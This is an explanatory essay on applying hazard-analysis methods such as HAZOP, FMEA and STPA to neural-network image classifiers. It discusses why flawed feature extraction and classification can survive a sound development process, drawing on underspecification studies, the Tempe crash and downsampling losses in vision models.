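# Failures of feature extraction and classification inside neural networks, and the case for safety analysis of their internal parts

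## Hazard analysis and the parts of an image classifier

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search a design for ways it could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Chemical plants, aircraft and railways have relied on it for decades. It now has to cover neural networks as well, because cars, robots and aircraft use them to recognise objects in camera images. Developers train these networks on examples instead of writing rules for their behaviour. Engineers usually analyse the whole vehicle or robot, and sometimes also how developers collected the data and trained the network. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this work can be thorough and still miss two failures inside the trained network: its earlier layers may extract poor features from the image, and its last layers may classify unreliably.

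### The vocabulary of safety engineering

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) defines a hazard as a source of potential harm. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines it more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss, such as a death or an injury, under worst-case conditions outside the system. On that definition, a release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a town is not, because engineers can't control the wind. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, such as a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle, but is not itself a hazard. A mitigation is anything that makes such a cause rarer or its consequences milder.

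Safety engineers distinguish between a failure and a fault. The textbook chapter *Failures and Failure Analysis* gives the example of a shutdown valve in a gas pipeline that feeds a production plant. In an emergency, the valve must close within, say, 15 seconds to stop the gas. *Extension to Chapter 3. FMECA*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines a failure as an event in which an item loses its ability to perform a required function. The valve fails when its closing time first exceeds 15 seconds. The fault is the state that follows, and it lasts until someone repairs the valve. An item can also have a fault without ever having failed. If the designer specified too weak a spring, the valve could never close in time, even when new. Lundteigen and Rausand call this a systematic fault.

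### Three methods of hazard analysis

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) grew out of work at the chemical company ICI in 1963. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, such as a pipe, a vessel or a pump, and writes down what each node should do (its design intent). The team then lists the node's attributes, such as flow, pressure and temperature, and combines each one with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". Each pair suggests a deviation. For the gas pipeline, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", for which Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP* lists causes such as a blockage, a burst pipe, a large leak or a wrongly fitted return valve. "Late" and "closing" give a shutdown valve that lets gas through for too long. The team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards for every credible deviation and skips the pairs that make no sense.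 The method depends on dividing the system, as IEC instructs, into parts whose design intent the team can adequately define, which is easy to do for a valve.

FMEA, or failure modes and effects analysis, examines a system part by part and traces each failure upwards to its effects. The US military issued the first guideline in 1949. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail to do its job. The shutdown valve might stay open on demand, close too slowly, leak when shut, or close when it should stay open. The analyst then notes what could cause each of these failure modes, such as corrosion, how it would affect neighbouring parts and the whole plant, and how anyone would notice it. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) also describes ways to rank failure modes by severity and other measures. A valve that cannot close is hard to notice because it stands open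 in normal operation, so the operators find out during a test or an emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand advise starting at the highest possible level of the system and going into more detail only where a failure would have unacceptable consequences. Starting too low gives a complete analysis but may waste effort and money.

STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, starts from the observation that accidents happen even when no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Deploying the landing legs produced noise in very sensitive touchdown sensors, the software treated the noise as a landing, and it shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software followed its requirements, which did not mention the noise. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first names the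 losses and hazards, then draws the system as control loops, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. For the pipeline, the controller might be shutdown logic that reads gas detectors and commands the valve. The analyst then looks for commands that would be unsafe in a particular context, and these come in four types:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires: no "close" during a gas leak.
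- It gives a command that creates a hazard: "open" while the leak continues.
- It gives a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order: "close" after gas has already filled the building.
- It stops a command too soon or holds it too long: the "close" signal ends before the valve has fully shut.

Finally, the analyst asks what could cause each unsafe command. For example, the detectors may be in the wrong place, so the shutdown logic gets no signal when there is a leak. Leveson writes that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, but the handbook omits the references needed to check this. Qi and colleagues preferred to build on HAZOP, which they considered easier to carry out and communicate.

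### From image to class

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A small one might classify four road signs: stop, speed limit, give way and no entry. If each picture is a grid of 64 × 64 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, the input is 12,288 numbers.

The first layer is a convolution, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. For example, a 3 × 3 filter on a single colour might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over an evenly bright patch, the products add up to 0. Over a patch with a black left column (0) and two white ones (1), they add up to 3. This filter therefore detects vertical edges where dark turns to light from left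 to right. A 3 × 3 filter that spans all three colours has 27 weights. A layer with 16 filters produces 16 new grids, called feature maps.

Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. For a grid with side n, a filter with side k, a border of zeros p pixels wide and stride s, the output has side ⌊(n + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1. With n = 64, k = 3 and p = 1, a stride of 1 keeps the side at 64 and a stride of 2 cuts it to 32. A larger stride reduces computation, but the layer samples the picture more coarsely and can lose small details.

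An activation function then changes each number on its own. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Without a step like this, two consecutive layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to one. The next step, pooling, usually keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe its purpose as preserving the main features while reducing parameters and computation. After pooling, the network retains the presence of an edge in the block but not its exact position.

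In the example, the first convolution has stride 1 and pooling shrinks its 16 maps to 32 × 32. A second convolution, with 32 filters and stride 2, produces maps of 16 × 16, and a second pooling step shrinks them to 8 × 8. Each number now depends on a wider patch of the original picture, so the later filters can respond to combinations of edges, such as the corner of an octagon. The 32 maps of 8 × 8 hold 2,048 numbers in total. Written as one list, these numbers are the feature vector φ(x), where x is the picture, and all the layers that produce it form the feature extractor.

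What remains is the classifier head. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. With four classes, the weights fill a table W with 4 rows and 2,048 columns, and the constants form a list b of four numbers. The head calculates four scores, z = Wφ(x) + b, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities: the probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. Scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. The probabilities always add up to 1, even if the picture shows a kitchen. The whole model is

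softmax(Wφ(x) + b).

The boundary between extractor and head is partly a matter of convention. Qi and colleagues associate feature extraction with the convolutional layers and classification with the fully connected ones. Other researchers count only the last layer as the head, even when other fully connected layers come before it. Both conventions put the boundary in the same place in the small network above.

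### Training, and the missing specification

Before training, the weights are random numbers. Developers supply pictures x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and a loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The usual loss for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 83% gives a loss of about 0.19, and one of 2% gives a loss of about 4. The training program calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the average loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. It adjusts W, b and the filters inside φ together.

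The loss depends only on the labels and the final probabilities. It is unaffected by whether φ(x) records the octagon, the lettering or the trees behind the sign, provided the head can get the right label out of it. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes deep learning systems as "lazy", with supervised classifiers learning only the features that suffice to tell the training classes apart. It cites a system that relied on snow in the background to distinguish bears from dogs. Multiplying φ(x) by any invertible matrix A and replacing W with WA⁻¹ also leaves every output unchanged, because WA⁻¹Aφ(x) = Wφ(x). Correct labels are therefore not enough to determine one correct φ.

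A HAZOP team looks for deviations from design intent, such as the 15 seconds the designer specified for the valve. A team that took a layer as its node would have no design intent to work from, because nobody specifies what the seventeenth feature map should respond to. The closest thing to a specification is the training data, which the National Academies point out will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

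### Wrong answers without a fault

If the classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, one possible cause is a hardware fault. The computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and *AFarePart* (2025) lists voltage noise, timing violations and radiation among the faults that can flip a bit. If a weight of 0.01 is stored in the standard 32-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 3.4 × 10³⁶, and every sum that uses the weight then uses this value. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) summarises earlier simulated attacks on image classifiers in which flipping a single well-chosen bit reduced accuracy by more than 90%.

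The other explanation is a learned insufficiency. No bits are corrupted, the code has no bug, and the network computes exactly what its weights specify, but the answer is wrong because of what the network learned. Both failures that Qi and colleagues describe can arise this way.

The usual remedies for hardware faults do not correct errors that a network has learned. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) stores critical weights three times and uses the majority value, which repairs a single flipped bit. But three intact copies of a badly trained network will produce the same wrong label. Failure statistics are also of limited help. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that techniques such as FMEA, as hardware engineers use them, rely on measured random failures, whereas software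 fails systematically, and that machine learning models share this problem and add others. A learned insufficiency has no wear-out rate, and how often it causes harm depends on how often the classifier encounters images that trigger it.

Standards for road vehicles draw a similar line. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either. ISO 21448 clearly applies when a perception module misses an object on the road with no hardware or software fault, an example from *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI systems and models themselves, and *AI Safety Assurance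 in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how engineers use it alongside ISO 26262.

In safety papers, an "ML component" is usually the whole trained model, seen as one part of a car or robot, which can mislead readers who come from machine learning. Qi and colleagues, for example, use the term for YOLO, an object detector with many layers. Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and none modelled anything smaller than an entire component. A "component-level" analysis of an emergency braking system may therefore treat the network as a single box, whose internal parts include layers, neurons and directions in the feature vector.

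## Why a sound development process can yield an unsound model

Qi and colleagues analyse the vehicle that carries the network and the process that produced it before they look at the network's layers. Their example is an underwater robot that must find its dock and enter it without a pilot. Software prepares the pictures from the robot's cameras, and the object detector YOLO locates the dock in them. A path planner then uses that location to steer the robot.

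### What the first two levels catch

Their method, HILLS (a hierarchical HAZOP-like method for learning-enabled systems), has three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and the flow of data. The second level is a process-level analysis, with nodes for data collection, labelling, preprocessing, deployment and the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step that developers fix before training. The third level covers feature extraction and object detection inside YOLO. These are some of the entries at the first two levels:

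| Level | Node | Deviation | Effect | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data transmission | No action | Erratic trajectory | Sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance; maximum safe distance when uncertain |
| System | Data transmission | No action | Insufficient energy | Sensor permanently sends no data | Camera health monitor |
| System | Data transmission | Part of action | Erratic trajectory | Corrupted sensor data | More robust camera |
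| Process | Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Labelling mistake | Sanity check of labels |
| Process | Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated input data | Detection based on where the data came from |
| Process | Preprocessing | Part of data washing | Incorrect data ranges | Incomplete cleaning | Consistency check |
| Process | Hyperparameter setting | Wrong setting | Inappropriate hyperparameter | Developer's mistake | Sanity check |

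"No action" is dangerous under water because the current pushes a passive vehicle off course. Some guide words needed new meanings at the process level, where "less" and "more" refer to amounts of data instead of quantities such as water in a chemical plant. Qi and colleagues also added "perturbed", for tampering by an attacker, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label. They call a deviation below the system level a latent hazard because a wrong label does no damage until some hardware acts on the model's output.

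A team that analyses only the system level can list misclassification as a possible cause of a crash, but some remedies depend on how the developers trained the model, and no system-level node covers training. At the process level, the team may trace the model's low accuracy to careless labelling or too little training.

Qi and colleagues claim that a network can still extract features poorly and classify unreliably after a team has dealt with every deviation in development. They state this in one sentence and conclude in another that the inside of the network needs its own safety analysis. They then describe the method, leaving the reader to supply the reasoning.

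### The argument in premises

One way to fill it in is this:

1. A HAZOP team finds a problem only as a deviation from the stated intent of some node.
2. The steps of development have stated intents, such as "every picture has the right label". Learned features have none.
3. Training rewards low loss, and many different sets of features can reach an equally low loss.
4. Therefore, a process that meets every stated intent still leaves open which features the network learns.

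A toy classifier shows how this can happen. It distinguishes stop signs from other signs using only two features, "octagon" and "trees", each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its score is s = w₁ · octagon + w₂ · trees − 3, and the probability it gives to "stop sign" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the training pictures, every stop sign happens to stand in front of trees and no other sign does. The weights (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3) therefore all give every stop sign a score of 3 and every other sign a score of −3, or probabilities of 95% and 5%, so all three versions have the same training loss. But for a stop sign on a treeless street, they give probabilities of 95%, 5% and 50%, respectively.

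The version with weights (0, 6) ignores an octagon feature that the extractor supplied, which is a classification failure. If the extractor had never recorded octagons, this would be an extraction failure. The loss on the training pictures would be the same in both cases.

A process without deviations can therefore produce a model with unsound features, so a clean development record is not enough to show that the features are sound. This doesn't mean that such a model is likely. The process still strongly influences what the network learns. For example, a few pictures of stop signs on treeless streets would have ruled out the weights (0, 6).

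It also does not follow that anyone has to look inside the network, because a single test picture from a treeless street would expose the problem. To conclude from the four premises that internal analysis is required, Qi and colleagues would also need the premise that tests of inputs and outputs miss some of these failures, or find them too late or at too high a cost. Defenders of black-box certification would dispute that premise.

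### How well the premises hold

HAZOP is designed to find only deviations from intent, whereas STPA also looks for accidents in which no part failed, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The argument therefore applies only to deviation-based methods, but HILLS is one of them at every level, including the third. If learned features have no stated intent, a HAZOP of the feature extractor has the same difficulty as a HAZOP of the development process.

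*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how machine learning fits the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions. It notes that developers can state their intent at a high level, with a requirement such as "identify pedestrians", and can specify carefully what data they need. But "pedestrian" may be a category that nobody can define fully by rules. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) makes the related point that if engineers could write a full specification, they might not need machine learning. According to Salay and colleagues, any structure people find inside a trained network is also unstable and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. A description of what one version's neurons are meant to do may therefore not apply to the next version.

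A team can still state partial intents in advance. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest filtering out false detections using the fact that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall. Similarly, a team could require that the trees behind a stop sign not affect its score. So the premise holds for complete specifications of learned features, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can say anything about them in advance.

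The best-supported premise is that models can reach the same loss using different features. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a weak predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the best test result would have learned almost nothing about how it handles pixelation.

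The effect persisted when D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much bigger image collection. Accuracy varied between copies by 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 1.9 points on very low-contrast ones.

They also trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more among the copies on that camera than on the standard test set. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras, meaning their stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies about equally well. Their calibration differed markedly on the new camera, so the development process had not determined how confident the model would be on those pictures.

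In the ResNet experiment, the spread of 2.4 points is small next to the fall from 75.9% to 19.7%. All 50 copies share that fall, so the seed can't explain it. A more likely explanation is that the training pictures contained little heavy pixelation, which a process-level analyst would call a gap in the data. The experiment does show that one process can produce networks that compute different functions, so something inside them must differ. But it measured only outputs, so the difference could be in the extractor, the head or both.

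Some evidence for the same premise comes from researchers who favour process-level analysis. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) trained a network to outline the liver in CT scans, using data from 131 patients. It did well on the test set. They then shifted every pixel slightly in whichever direction raised the loss. The scan looked nearly the same to a human, but the network's outline was clearly worse, a weakness that the good test results had not revealed.

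### Whether a better process analysis would have caught it

A defender of process-level analysis can accept all of this and still object that every such failure comes from a deviation in data or testing that a better team would have identified. On this view, the stop sign images needed more varied backgrounds, and the eye classifier needed pictures from the new camera.

The objection has support. Smith and colleagues list ways in which a learned component can contribute to a hazard, and many of the causes they give arise during development: unbalanced sampling, a training objective that ignores safety thresholds, or validation that leaves out relevant conditions. One of their examples is a lane-keeping system whose developers didn't consider roadworks. The system may correctly measure its distance to lane markings that workers have removed but that are still faintly visible, and so steer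 into the next lane. Mercolli and colleagues observe that bad outcomes often come from the workflow rather than a technical failure. They recommend mapping the whole clinical process and applying FMEA and fault trees to it, as radiation oncologists already do.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that the choice of a "root cause" for an accident is arbitrary, because an investigator can always add earlier events. Similarly, when a trained model fails, there is always some picture that would have helped if someone had collected it. The guide word "incomplete" applies to every dataset, so an entry of "incomplete data" on a worksheet fits any failure and doesn't help a team identify a specific one. The fair test is whether a team could have named the missing property before the failure.

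A competent team can sometimes anticipate a problem, such as that a hospital may buy a new type of camera. Other problems are harder to foresee. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. This flaw in the data is obvious once someone has pointed it out, but until then the ink was one of an enormous number of things in the pictures that might correlate with the diagnosis.

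The 50 copies of ResNet-50 are the most difficult case for the objection. The copies that did best and worst on pixelated pictures were trained with the same data, labels and settings, but different random seeds. Nobody intends a particular seed, so no seed is a deviation. The objector can still say that the developers should have tested on pixelated pictures. D'Amour and colleagues would agree, since they recommend stating what behaviour the application requires, testing for it directly, and finding training methods that favour it. They don't propose inspecting the network's parts.

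The objection is therefore right about the failures that a team can foresee, and there are probably many. People call the others "data deviation" only after they happen. To know how large each group is, someone would have to count how many failures real teams write down in advance, and none of these works includes such a count.

### Whether all model failures are alike

Salay and colleagues give a different reason for leaving failure analysis unchanged. They accept that machine learning has its own kinds of fault, for example in the network's topology, the learning algorithm or the training set. But they argue that such a fault can only raise the error rate, and that the resulting failure is always a wrong output for some input. Ordinary software usually fails in the same way, so the failure analysis ISO 26262 already recommends should work for both.

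That may be enough for tracing the effects of a failure upwards through the car, but it is of little use for repairing the model. A shutdown valve closes too slowly whether its spring has corroded or was too weak from the start, but fitting a new spring of the same type helps only in the first case. Likewise, if the feature vector contains no trace of the octagon, retraining the head can't recover it. If the octagon is there but the head doesn't use it, retraining the head may be enough, as it largely was in the Waterbirds experiment with photographs of birds. Salay and colleagues don't deny this, and they recommend that the standard require fault-detection tools designed for machine learning, so the disagreement is mostly about where the special treatment should begin.

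Two DC-10 accidents show the danger of fixing the wrong cause. In 1972, as Leveson recounts, a cargo door opened in flight and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. In 1974 the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

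"Wrong output" is also too broad to be a useful failure mode. An FMEA of a valve lists closing slowly and leaking when shut as separate failure modes because their effects differ. Likewise, a classifier that always mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist can have a different effect from one whose label changes several times a second, depending on how the rest of the car uses the labels.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

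Leveson's own, more fundamental objection is that safety is a property of the whole system, and that high reliability of the parts is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. She considers part-by-part FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis, and an analysis that starts from layers or neurons starts at an even lower level than that.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that reliable parts can interact unsafely, so reliability isn't sufficient for safety. An example from machine learning is a lane-keeping system that accurately follows the traces of removed lane markings. Reliability isn't necessary for safety either. An underwater vehicle that mistakes its dock for a rock and stays away has made a safe error.

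The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a good test of this view, because a misclassification was involved and investigators reconstructed it second by second. A test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published what the system recorded:

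| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
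| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The changes of label did harm because, after each one, the tracking software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Without a history or a goal for an object labelled "other", the software treated it as stationary. If an object kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software assigned it the goal of travelling along its lane. None of these predictions had her crossing in front of the car.

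The system did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, so the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and she died.

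The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. None of the NTSB's recommendations concerns the classifier. The agency considered it normal for a system under development to have trouble identifying objects, and thought other safeguards should have compensated for this.

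Much of this supports Leveson. If the software had kept the object's earlier positions, they would have shown it moving steadily across the road, whatever its label. Uber made that change after the crash without needing to know which features had misled the classifier. It is also hard to argue that the problem was clear only in hindsight, because Uber's training prepared operators for pedestrians who cross between crosswalks, yet the system had no built-in goal for them.

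The classifier still mattered, because according to the NTSB, the system could have used the woman's observed speed and direction to predict that she would cross if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The newer software improved both classification and tracking, so the simulation can't show whether either improvement alone would have saved her.

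The Tempe crash shows that engineers need to know how a classifier's errors vary over time before they can design the software that depends on it. It is much weaker evidence for examining the network's internal parts, because the changing labels were visible in the network's outputs.

### When the inner level can be skipped

Qi and colleagues assume that mitigations are easier at the higher levels, and write that a team may stop before the inner level once it has found and mitigated all hazards. This concession fits Leveson's view better than their own claim that internal analysis is required. The underwater vehicle's acoustic guidance is an example of how such a mitigation could work. It uses a different sensor, so it can help the vehicle find the dock when YOLO fails, whatever the reason. Salay and colleagues similarly suggest that cars use several pedestrian recognisers with different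 models and training sets, so that disagreement between them warns of a possible mistake. Mercolli and colleagues also think that strictly requiring interpretable models in medicine may be too restrictive, although they let interpretability count in the risk assessment.

It is hard to know when a team has found all the hazards. A team that stops looking early has to judge its mitigations without knowing how the network fails, and some mitigations depend on how it fails. Acoustic guidance works regardless of YOLO's confidence, but "maximum safe distance when uncertain" works only if uncertainty is detected at the right moment. If that signal comes from YOLO's own confidence, the vehicle will head straight in when YOLO is confidently wrong about the dock.

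## Failures of feature extraction

If YOLO makes a wrong prediction about the dock with high confidence, the error may have begun in its feature extractor or in the head, the layers that use the extracted features. Extraction fails when the features φ(x) lack the information the task needs, or hold it in a form the head cannot use.

In the strict sense, information is missing if two pictures x and x′ need different labels but φ(x) = φ(x′). Any head then gives both pictures the same scores, so it mislabels at least one of them. In practice the two vectors are rarely identical, but a tiny difference between them helps little if the vectors of pictures in the same class differ by more.

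The form of the information matters too. Suppose a network must decide whether the car ahead is signalling a turn, and φ(x) contains two numbers, L and R. L is 1 if the left indicator is lit and 0 if not, and R is the same for the right indicator. One lit indicator means a turn, and two mean hazard lights. A linear head calculates s = w₁L + w₂R + b and outputs "turning" if s is positive. The scores for "left only" and "right only" add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for "neither" and "both". No linear head can be right in all four cases, because the first sum would have to be positive and the second zero or negative. A head with one more layer could solve the problem, so whether this counts as an extraction failure depends on where the analyst draws the boundary between extractor and head.

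Extraction can fail because the architecture discards a detail, training never produces the feature, units stop responding, or an unfamiliar input produces the features of a familiar one.

### Detail lost to downsampling

A layer with stride 2, which samples every second pixel, can erase thin stripes. If a row of pixels has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, the layer keeps 1, 1. If the camera moves by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the layer keeps 0, 0. Later layers therefore receive a solid white or solid black bar instead of stripes. This is aliasing, the effect that makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. Samples taken two pixels apart can only represent patterns that take more than four pixels to repeat, and these stripes repeat every two.

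Pooling has the same weakness. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Keeping the larger number of each pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang blurs the values slightly before discarding any, which brings the two results much closer together. On ImageNet, the blur raised by up to 2.1 percentage points the share of pictures that ResNet-50 labels the same way after two different shifts. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy also rose slightly with the blur, so the less stable pooling had not been producing better features.

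Downsampling doesn't have to lose information at every step. Sunkara and Luo (2022), in *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling*, split each feature map into four smaller ones that together contain every original number. Training then determines what the next layer keeps. But a network usually has to shrink its data somewhere. The four-sign classifier described earlier reduces 12,288 numbers to 2,048, so it can't preserve every difference between pictures.

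Small objects are most at risk. YOLOv5 and ResNet-50 both halve the width of the picture five times, so one cell of the final grid corresponds to a width of 32 pixels. An object 12 pixels square fills about 14% of the cell's area, and the rest is background. When Sunkara and Luo replaced the strided convolutions in YOLOv5, average precision on small objects (a combined score for finding and locating them) rose from 14.1 to 16.0 in the smallest version and from 31.8 to 32.4 in the largest. The new versions also had more parameters, so the change in downsampling may not explain the whole gain.

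The problem persists in newer detectors. Many transformer-based ones discard their finest feature map to save computation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection*, point out that objects up to 4 pixels wide shrink to nearly a single point even on a grid with stride 4. Restoring the finest map improved average precision by 1.4 to 1.6 points on three datasets of aerial and traffic images. They could not restore it unchanged, because it also responds strongly to background texture.

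A vision transformer begins by cutting the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turning each into a list of numbers called a token. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note that this is equivalent to a convolution whose stride is the patch width. The transformer they tested, XCiT-Small, labels 82.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they counted a picture as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every shift of up to six pixels, accuracy fell to 70.9%. A version redesigned to avoid aliasing scored 81.3% on the same test, but took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

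Large pretrained backbones, the general-purpose feature extractors that developers reuse for many tasks, are not immune either. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop of each picture by a single pixel, as a tiny turn of the camera would. They then used the features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. The table shows how often at least one such shift changed the result:

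| Model | Most similar picture changes | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 14% |
| OpenCLIP | 43% | 15% |
| DINOv2 | 38% | 7% |
| AFC, a convolutional network designed against aliasing | 10% | 3% |

The search is a strict test because several pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar to another one. The gap between the columns shows that features can shift noticeably and still carry the information about the class, so most of these shifts are harmless for naming the object. They matter more for a task that depends on fine differences, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene. Ercan (2026) tested this task in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, using features from the newer DINOv3. Averaging the results over four positions of the patch grid raised the overlap with the correct regions only from 52.9% to 53.5% and took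 four times as long.

Today's vision-language models can lose detail before the network receives the picture. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) explain that Claude's service shrinks an 8000 × 6000 drone photo so much that a car 20 pixels wide arrives about 6 pixels wide. They tested the effect with printed codes under two settings of the service. One setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the other, so it should make text legible at 1/1.74 of the size. On the largest pictures, the measured ratio between legible text sizes was 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that shrinking explains nearly all of the effect. Cutting real photos into tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points for the Claude and Gemini models. When a detail was lost, the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for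 the Claude models.

A model can sometimes find an object that fills only a third of a cell. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) measured how many tokens an object must span for a model to find it half the time. This threshold ranged from less than 0.3 tokens to 1.28, depending on the model. They also varied the number of tokens Gemini 3.8 used for the same pictures, and the share of 8-pixel targets it found rose from 44% to 71%.

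A process-level analysis could detect most of these losses with simple arithmetic. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide appears 12 pixels wide at 62.5 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 4.5 seconds. A team that knows the stride and any resizing can compare the 12 pixels with the smallest size that was reliable in its tests. Sensitivity to small shifts is harder to calculate, but developers can measure it by shifting their test pictures.

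### Features the network never learned

Even when the architecture preserves a detail, training may not produce a feature that represents it. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Its slope with respect to the correct class's score is −(1 − p), and its slopes with respect to the other scores add up to 1 − p, so every weight update shrinks as p approaches 1. An untrained classifier with four classes starts at about p = 0.25, where the slope for the correct class has a magnitude of 0.75. Once an easy feature has raised p to 0.99, that magnitude is 0.01, so the signal that could build a harder feature is 75 times weaker.

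Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to rely on the easy feature. The best-known test joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photo from CIFAR-10. In the training pictures, each class has its own digit and its own type of object, so either half is enough to get the label right. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports results for four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, on three such datasets. The networks still separated the classes perfectly after the photos were randomised. Randomising the digits showed that the networks had relied on the digits alone, although a classifier that used both halves could still have used the photos.

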